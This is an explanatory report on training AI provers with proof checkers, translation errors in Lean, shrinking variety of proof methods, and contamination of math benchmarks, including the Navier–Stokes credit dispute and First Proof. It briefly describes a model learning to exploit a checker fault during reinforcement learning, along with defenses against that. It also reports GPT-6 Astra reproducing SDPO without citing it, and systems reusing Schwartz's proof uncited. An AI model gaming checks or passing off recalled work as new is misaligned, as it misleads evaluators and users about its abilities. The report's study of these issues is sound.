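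In the extreme case from Dong and Ma's work, only 131 of 2.5 million attempted proofs were correct. A checker that wrongly accepted one attempt in 10,000 would have let through about 250 wrong proofs, nearly twice the number of correct ones. Language-model graders are far less accurate than this, so expert iteration on very hard problems needs a proof checker like Lean.

Over many rounds of training, the checker's biases also matter. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that, for a simple statistical model, repeated filtering improves the results at first but eventually makes them match the checker's assumptions, whether or not those are true. They then trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on those of its own images that a checker found most realistic. With a strong checker, the final model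 was almost as good as one trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker checkers, the results stopped improving early or got worse. Similarly, a grader of informal proofs that always overlooks the same unjustified step would favour proofs containing that step in every round.

A simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) suggests that the harm from a flawed checker can be modest. With a flawed checker, the error rate fell from 33% to 25% and then stopped improving, while with a perfect checker it reached zero. However, the version with the perfect checker also trained on more items. When both versions trained only on items that their checker had rejected, the flawed checker raised the model's own error rate by about two percentage points.

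Formal mathematics avoids most of these problems. Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof, and a correct proof stays correct, so developers can keep adding to the same collection. People also keep supplying new problems. But Lean checks neither informal proofs nor whether a formal statement is worth proving.

### Bad training data that Lean accepts

Many of the translation errors that pass Lean's check come from Lean's conventions. In *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of formalised open problems, about 35% of the classified errors come from how Lean represents numbers and operations. Subtraction of natural numbers, for example, never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Other errors come from missing brackets, wrong quantifiers or missing assumptions. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) mentions translations that turn "if and only if" into a one-way implication.

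Mistranslating a statement into formal language often does little harm, since a valid proof of a different theorem is still correct mathematics. It does more harm if the developer trains the model on the original wording paired with the formal version, because the model then learns the wrong translation.

Contradictory assumptions are worse. Suppose an exercise is to prove that n ≤ 4 for every natural number n with n − 5 < 0. If the translator uses Lean's natural numbers, n − 5 is never below zero, so no n satisfies the assumption. Anything follows from a contradictory assumption, so Lean will accept a proof that n ≤ 4, but also a proof that n = 1,000. A model trained on many such examples may learn to look for contradictions in the assumptions instead of solving the problem.

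Statements with contradictory assumptions are easy to prove, so expert iteration collects too many of them. Suppose 2% of the statements are contradictory and the model proves 90% of those. If it proves half of the sound statements, the contradictory ones make up 3.5% of the proved statements. If the sound statements are harder and it proves only 5% of them, that share rises to 27%.

A developer can ask the prover to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone, and discard the statement if the prover succeeds. Finding an example that satisfies all the assumptions is even better, since this proves that they are consistent. Tsoukalas and colleagues used a related safeguard when they had Gemini translate 492 open questions about integer sequences. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence.

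If the proof checker has a fault, a model could quickly learn to exploit it during reinforcement learning, because the same trick may work on every problem. The developer can run accepted proofs through several independent checkers. The developer can also include some false statements among the problems, since an accepted "proof" of one would reveal the fault.

### How common are translation errors?

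Most published error rates are for benchmarks and research collections, not training sets.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people translated and reviewed. Three rounds of AI auditing then found translation errors in 11 of them. Seven of the others came from papers that had left out a necessary assumption, usually a trivial one. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports errors in about 40% of the formal statements in a standard benchmark of school and competition problems.

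| Collection | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Statements from the *Annals of Mathematics*, after human review | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| miniF2F, school and competition problems | about 40% |
| Formal Conjectures, open problems | 511 corrections in a collection of 3,604 statements |
| Bailey and colleagues' sample of training statements | 1,677 of 5,000 (34%) |

Only the last row concerns a training set, and it leaves out statements that are wrong but provable. Nobody seems to have measured the share of proved statements that are mistranslated or have contradictory assumptions, though this rate matters most for training.

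People also miss errors when they check translations. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a majority of the human reviewers accepted at least three translations of textbook statements that Lean showed to be wrong. AI audits catch most errors but also flag many correct statements, according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026). These false alarms are a nuisance in a small benchmark, where an expert has to look at every warning, but a developer with a million training statements can discard everything the audit flags.

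Translation errors can also make a sound proof look wrong. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a project that translated informal proofs into Lean step by step and used the failures to label mistakes, so that the labels could train a grader of informal proofs. In an early check, a judge found no mistake in 20 of the 47 proofs labelled incorrect. Often the mathematics was fine and only the translation had failed. The researchers removed proofs whose first failure came from the translation, but a grader trained on the original labels would have learned to reject many sound arguments.

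### Wrong proofs on the open web

Informal proofs on the web can enter pretraining data unchecked. Nobody seems to have counted the wrong AI proofs in circulation. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 October papers within days, but it probably checks its papers more carefully than most people who post a chatbot's proof.

Human referees can't check every AI-generated paper. Tsoukalas and colleagues had people review all 44 proofs their agent found about integer sequences, but this would be impractical for thousands of long papers. Weinreich points out that even before AI papers arrived, journal editors often struggled to find a single referee, and he expects companies to offer AI referees. These could help catch obvious mistakes, but a referee based on the same model as the author may miss the same mistakes the author did.

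Publishers' rules have mostly concerned responsibility. In 2023 arXiv, the main server for mathematics preprints, told authors that they were fully responsible for anything an AI tool wrote in their papers and could not list the tool as an author. Many journals adopted similar rules. These rules give authors a reason to be careful, but a developer can't use them to identify correct proofs.

There doesn't seem to be any direct evidence that wrong AI proofs have made later models worse at mathematics. Such proofs are probably a tiny share of any large pretraining corpus, since even the whole October release would be about one millionth of it. A much larger share of junk can do damage. *It's All Training* cites an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which a model stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge when seven-eighths of its training data was junk.

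Flawed proofs could still make up most of a model's training data on a particular problem. A famous open conjecture may attract dozens of wrong proofs before anyone finds a correct one, and a model asked about it might repeat their most common mistake. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same data, adding flawed proofs of a few theorems to one copy's data, and comparing the two on those theorems and related ones.

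### Fewer methods and styles

A collection of proofs can become less varied even if every proof is correct. Lean will accept a hundred copies of the same argument, and a model trained on them may lose the ability to use other approaches. Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's approaches within a single training run, and the two effects could make each other worse.

Rare methods are the most likely to disappear. Suresh and colleagues calculate how quickly a rare word is lost when each model learns only from the previous one's output, so that a lost word cannot return. If proof techniques behaved like words, a technique that appeared in one proof would have about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds of training. With ten proofs the chance would be 82%, and with a hundred the technique would be almost certain to survive.

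Rewarding early successes can speed up the loss. Suppose a model is equally likely to try two valid methods but, by chance, succeeds with the first before the second. In Avestimehr and colleagues' model of retraining, each round of training multiplies the odds in favour of the first method by a constant. If the constant is e^0.1 (about 1.105) and the second method still hasn't succeeded, the odds reach 148 to 1 after 50 rounds. The model may then never try the second method often enough to succeed with it.

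The remedy in their model is to pull each new version partway back towards a fixed original. With a fairly weak pull, the odds in this example would never exceed about 7.4 to 1. Goedel-Prover's developers did something similar when they restarted each round from the same base model.

Checkers can also reduce variety. Yi and colleagues found that their image checker disproportionately rejected digits that were harder to generate. Lean accepts a correct proof whatever method it uses, but the prover will fail more often with unfamiliar methods, so fewer proofs that use them will pass.

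Variety of style is easier to restore than variety of method. *It's All Training* reports that a single large model wrote questions in a narrow range of phrasings and formats, even when the developers rotated its instructions. They instead trained a smaller model to follow randomly chosen requirements, such as question type, difficulty and the kind of person asking. A developer could vary the wording of proofs in the same way, but a reworded proof still uses the same method.

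There is much less evidence about methods, and nobody seems to have measured whether successive generations of provers use fewer of them. Lean would make this fairly easy to study, because software can list the library theorems that each proof uses. Researchers could give every generation the same problems and count how many different theorems appear in its proofs.

Developers could also use these lists to choose training data. For each theorem, they could keep several proofs that rely on different results, rather than only one proof or only the shortest. This would preserve methods that the model already uses, as would keeping the model close to an earlier version during training. Methods that it never tries would still have to come from people or from another model.

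## When does a published solution spoil tests of later models?

Publishing a solution lets mathematicians and later models use it, but it also makes the problem less useful as a test of those models. If a new model proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, it may have found the argument itself or be repeating OpenAI's October paper.

A solution can reach a model in four ways:

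- Training text: the developer trained the model on the solution or on a description of it.
- Search: the model finds the solution on the web during the test.
- Users' prompts: someone pastes an unpublished draft into an AI tool, and the company later trains on the conversation.
- A close variant: the model knows the proof of a similar theorem and adapts it.

Each route needs its own precautions. Turning off web search doesn't help if the model has memorised the proof, and removing a theorem from the training text leaves its variants in place. Variants are also the hardest to judge, because mathematicians routinely adapt known proofs. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom draw on a 2026 lecture by Tao to describe contamination as a spectrum, which runs from reproducing a proof in the training data towards recombining known techniques in ways that can amount to real research.

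### Old solutions to "open" problems

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about Erdős Problem 339, which Bloom's site listed as open, and got a reference to a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine other Erdős problems and partial solutions to 11 more.

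That autumn, OpenAI employees claimed on X that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems. Tao and Bloom soon clarified that the model had only found solutions already in the literature, as heise online reports. This was useful to mathematicians, who had lost track of these solutions, but it didn't show that GPT-5 could prove new theorems.

A problem listed as open may already have a published solution, which can be very hard to find by ordinary means. Google's Gemini found a remark in a 1981 paper that settles Erdős Problem 1089, although its author didn't know that it did. By February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the solved list, mostly by searching the literature.

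### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Euler equations are the version without viscosity. The Millennium Prize problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Under the official statement, a blowup also counts if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to construct such blowups by combining infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough. By 2023 the pair had constructed a blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. The remaining task was to make the total force smooth.

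Two groups using AI then did this within weeks of each other. The dates come from Quanta Magazine, Tao and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 22 August | Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge have a Lean-checked blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
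| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium Prize problems have been solved, and starts the model on all the open ones |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish a blowup proof for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force |
| 7 September | Buckmaster publishes the Euler result and his account of the dispute |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces its proof |
| 20 November | Buckmaster and Alpöge release a blowup proof for Navier–Stokes with no outside force |

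Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the pair's method after hearing of their unpublished work. The pair had also been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Awan (2026) recounts in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that Buckmaster asked whether the new model had seen or trained on those sessions. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not immediately say whether it had trained on the sessions. He has not accused the company of using the drafts, and says he doesn't know whether it did.

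OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. In its announcement, the company said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. In a later statement quoted by Smithsonian magazine, it said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

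Those two months include August, when the pair had their Euler proof checked. But they had been working on the project for most of the year, and the statement does not cover older prompts. Outsiders can't check either side's account without OpenAI's training records.

Comparing the proofs doesn't settle the matter either. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the model solved the Euler problem by completely different means. The article adds that the model's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. But both groups relied heavily on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a cached copy of the internet, so they could have arrived at a similar method without any private data. OpenAI also says it gave each official version of the problem to separate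 sets of agents, so some would have been looking for a blowup with a force anyway.

Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour of other people's progress led it to try the Millennium problems, at a cost that Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts in the millions of dollars. The rumour contained no proof, but it was a kind of hint because it influenced which problems OpenAI's model attempted.

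According to Axios, OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, but mathematicians with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out to keep their drafts from being used for training.

### The proof without a force

The November proof takes a different route from the layered construction. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes this route as one of the expected ones. With heavy use of AI, Buckmaster and Alpöge numerically built an approximate solution that is "discretely self-similar", then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

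Such a flow repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. If we halve all the lengths in a Navier–Stokes flow, double the speeds and divide the times by four, we get another valid flow. Suppose that after one second a flow has turned into a half-sized copy of itself at twice the speed. The next copy takes 1/4 of a second to form, the one after that 1/16, and so on. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, by which time the speed has doubled infinitely often. (The actual proof need not use a factor of 2.)

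This is a stronger kind of result than OpenAI's, because the fluid blows up without an external force. The paper has a Lean formalisation, but Tao says it needs more work before it is a properly written proof.

Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution could also spoil a problem by appearing in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Mathematicians value the Navier–Stokes problem largely for the ideas they develop while working on it, and a proof that nobody learns from could end that work early. The November result shows that OpenAI's proof did not stop progress on the equations, but it doesn't fully answer Tao's concern, since AI did much of the November work too.

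### Inventing a method or remembering it

An experiment on AI research shows how quickly a test can stop being valid. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods, and Claude Fable 5 found nothing that worked.

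Before Epoch finished its report, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the paper. One of these models, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. It never cited SDPO as its source, although it had searched the starting code for that name. A reader of only its final report could have mistaken the method for a new discovery. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments.

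No model matched the original result, even when Epoch gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper. A model that knows a training method still has to make it work. Memorising a proof does more damage to a test, because the model can then complete the whole task by writing the proof out.

The newer models were also more capable in general, so we can't attribute all of Astra's higher score to memory.

### Unpublished problems

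Epoch had relied on the models' training cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. This protects a test only until models with later cutoffs appear, and only if the models can't search the web. A result may also circulate in talks or drafts long before its publication.

First Proof, which tests AI systems on mathematicians' unpublished research problems, tries to avoid this by keeping the solutions private until the test is over. This proved hard in its first round, in February 2026. The organisers had checked their problems on language models, but someone soon found a partial proof of Martin Hairer's problem in an archived copy of his website. Participants ran their own systems, and the organisers did not formally grade the answers. OpenAI acknowledged using human judgement to pick the best of a few attempts on some problems.

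*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes much stricter rules for the second round. Contributors could discuss their problems with an AI system only if the provider kept none of the data. The organisers tested the candidate problems on several models under the same terms and dropped two problems whose answers followed quickly from published results. They could not test ChatGPT 5.5 Pro this way because it was not available on those terms. They then ran every system themselves, with one attempt per problem, and about 30 experts graded the anonymised solutions.

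First Proof (2026) reports that the same two entrants did better in the third round, in October:

| | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved by at least one system | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| ProofCouncil, a university-led system that makes many model calls | 7, for about $3,200 | 9, for $1,888 |
| OpenAI's best public model on its own | 5, for $117 | 7, for $36 |

These scores do not reflect flaws in citations or presentation. The rounds used different problems, and the third allowed longer proofs and penalised wrong answers, so the improvement is only a rough measure of progress.

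An unpublished problem can still resemble one with a published solution. Richard Schwartz had proved that a strip of paper one unit wide must be more than √3 ≈ 1.73 units long to form a smooth Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For the second round, he replaced the paper with a strip of triangles that each change shape slightly, so his theorem didn't apply directly. A system would have to find its own proof, or recognise that his paper was relevant and adapt its argument.

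Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's argument. Two of those three reused even the labels in his paper without citing it. A close variant had contaminated the problem as a test of originality, but the systems did very well at reusing a published method. Schwartz had estimated that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years.

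Each unpublished problem can be used only once, because the organisers release the solutions afterwards. New problems are also becoming easier for models to solve. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians compiled in the spring. Five models tried each question once and left 41 unsolved. Further attempts, including some by models that think for longer, left two unsolved.

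### Other precautions

A private test set can last longer, because its owner never publishes the questions. But the owner usually has to send the questions to a company to test its model, and outsiders have to trust everyone who sees them. In January 2025 Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had promised not to train on them, and Epoch kept a separate set that the company hadn't seen.

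A test that uses open problems doesn't need to be kept secret, because there should be no solution to leak. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Each model had a budget of $300 per problem and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the other four models solved none, so the test can't show which of those four is best. Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't establish whether it is new, so a forgotten solution could still count as a discovery.

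Altering a problem can reveal whether a model is reciting an old answer. The odd Banks–Martin conjecture suits this test because it fails if the set of primes may contain 2. A tester could ask for a proof or disproof of that version, and a model that had only memorised the published proof might repeat it, including the step that no longer holds. However, a strong model may adapt a memorised proof correctly, and small changes can make a problem much harder or easier.

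Developers can also search the training data for the test questions, usually by looking for long runs of identical words. This misses translations, rewordings and Lean versions of the same proof. Most outsiders can't run this search because the leading companies don't publish their training data. Outsiders can instead give a model the beginning of a question and see whether it completes the text word for word. If it does, the question was almost certainly in its training data, but a failure doesn't prove that it wasn't.

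### How much contamination changes scores

Suppose a share c of the test problems has leaked and the model solves all of those. If it would otherwise have solved a share s of them, its score rises by c(1 − s). When a tenth of the problems leak, a model that would have scored 30% gains 7 percentage points, but one that would have scored 90% gains only 1. Contamination therefore helps weak models more and can hide differences between models.

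*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), by Mingqi Wu and colleagues, reports a severe case. Given the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions. It answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the full question. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On questions published after Qwen's release, Qwen's completion rate was zero.

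This had already misled researchers. Several groups had reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when reinforcement learning rewarded them at random. Wu and colleagues found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems. Many experiments on whether training creates new ability also used Qwen models, so their results on older benchmarks warrant some caution.

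Altered problems show a smaller effect. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues changed 279 of the hardest problems in a related collection so that the original methods no longer worked. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16 percentage points, and that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by about 13. Some of this drop may have occurred because the altered problems were harder. Models can also fail by applying a familiar method where it doesn't work, even if they never memorised the original question.

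### An experiment to separate recall from transfer

None of these tests measures what a model gains from training on one new result. Measuring that requires comparing two models that differ only in whether they trained on the result.

The proof of Problem 1196 is a convenient example. We could take a model whose training data ends before April 2026, when the proof appeared, and make two copies. The first trains on ordinary text mixed with many rewordings of the proof. The second trains on the same mixture, except that number theory of similar length and difficulty replaces the proof. Neither copy can search the web. Both then attempt three sets of problems:

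| Test problems | What an advantage for the first copy would suggest |
|---|---|
| Problem 1196 itself | Recall |
| Problems that need a random chain but not the theorem, such as 858 and 1217 | Transfer of the method |
| Equally hard problems that need other methods | A general improvement, unrelated to the method |

Suppose the first copy solves 30% of the problems that need a random chain and the second solves 10%. If they solve 22% and 20% of the unrelated problems, the estimated transfer is (30 − 10) − (22 − 20) = 18 percentage points.

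A third copy could train only on the statement of the theorem, to measure how much it helps to know the result without the proof. Giving the second copy the proof in its input would show whether training on the proof provides any benefit beyond having it in context.

The training text must leave out the follow-up results, since the paper that explains the random chain also solves Problem 1217. The model must also be one that rarely finds the method by itself. GPT-5.4 Pro would be a poor choice, because it built some kind of random chain in most of Arb Research's reruns.

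The main practical difficulty is that a single new method has few suitable test problems. Researchers could use, say, 40 new results at once, training one copy of a model on half of them and a second copy on the other half. Each copy would then serve as the control for the results the other was trained on. With three test problems per result, the two training runs would give 120 comparisons. Repeating the runs would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

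It is unclear whether anyone has run the full experiment on research-level mathematics, but earlier work covers parts of it. Schwartz's problem required his method rather than his theorem, but First Proof had no matching model that hadn't seen his paper. Epoch tested Fable 5 with and without the SDPO paper in its input, but not in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li controlled exactly what their models trained on, but they studied invented facts rather than methods of proof.

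AI companies could run the experiment most easily, because they have older versions of their models and know what went into the training data. University researchers could run a smaller experiment with an open model that can solve some of the test problems.
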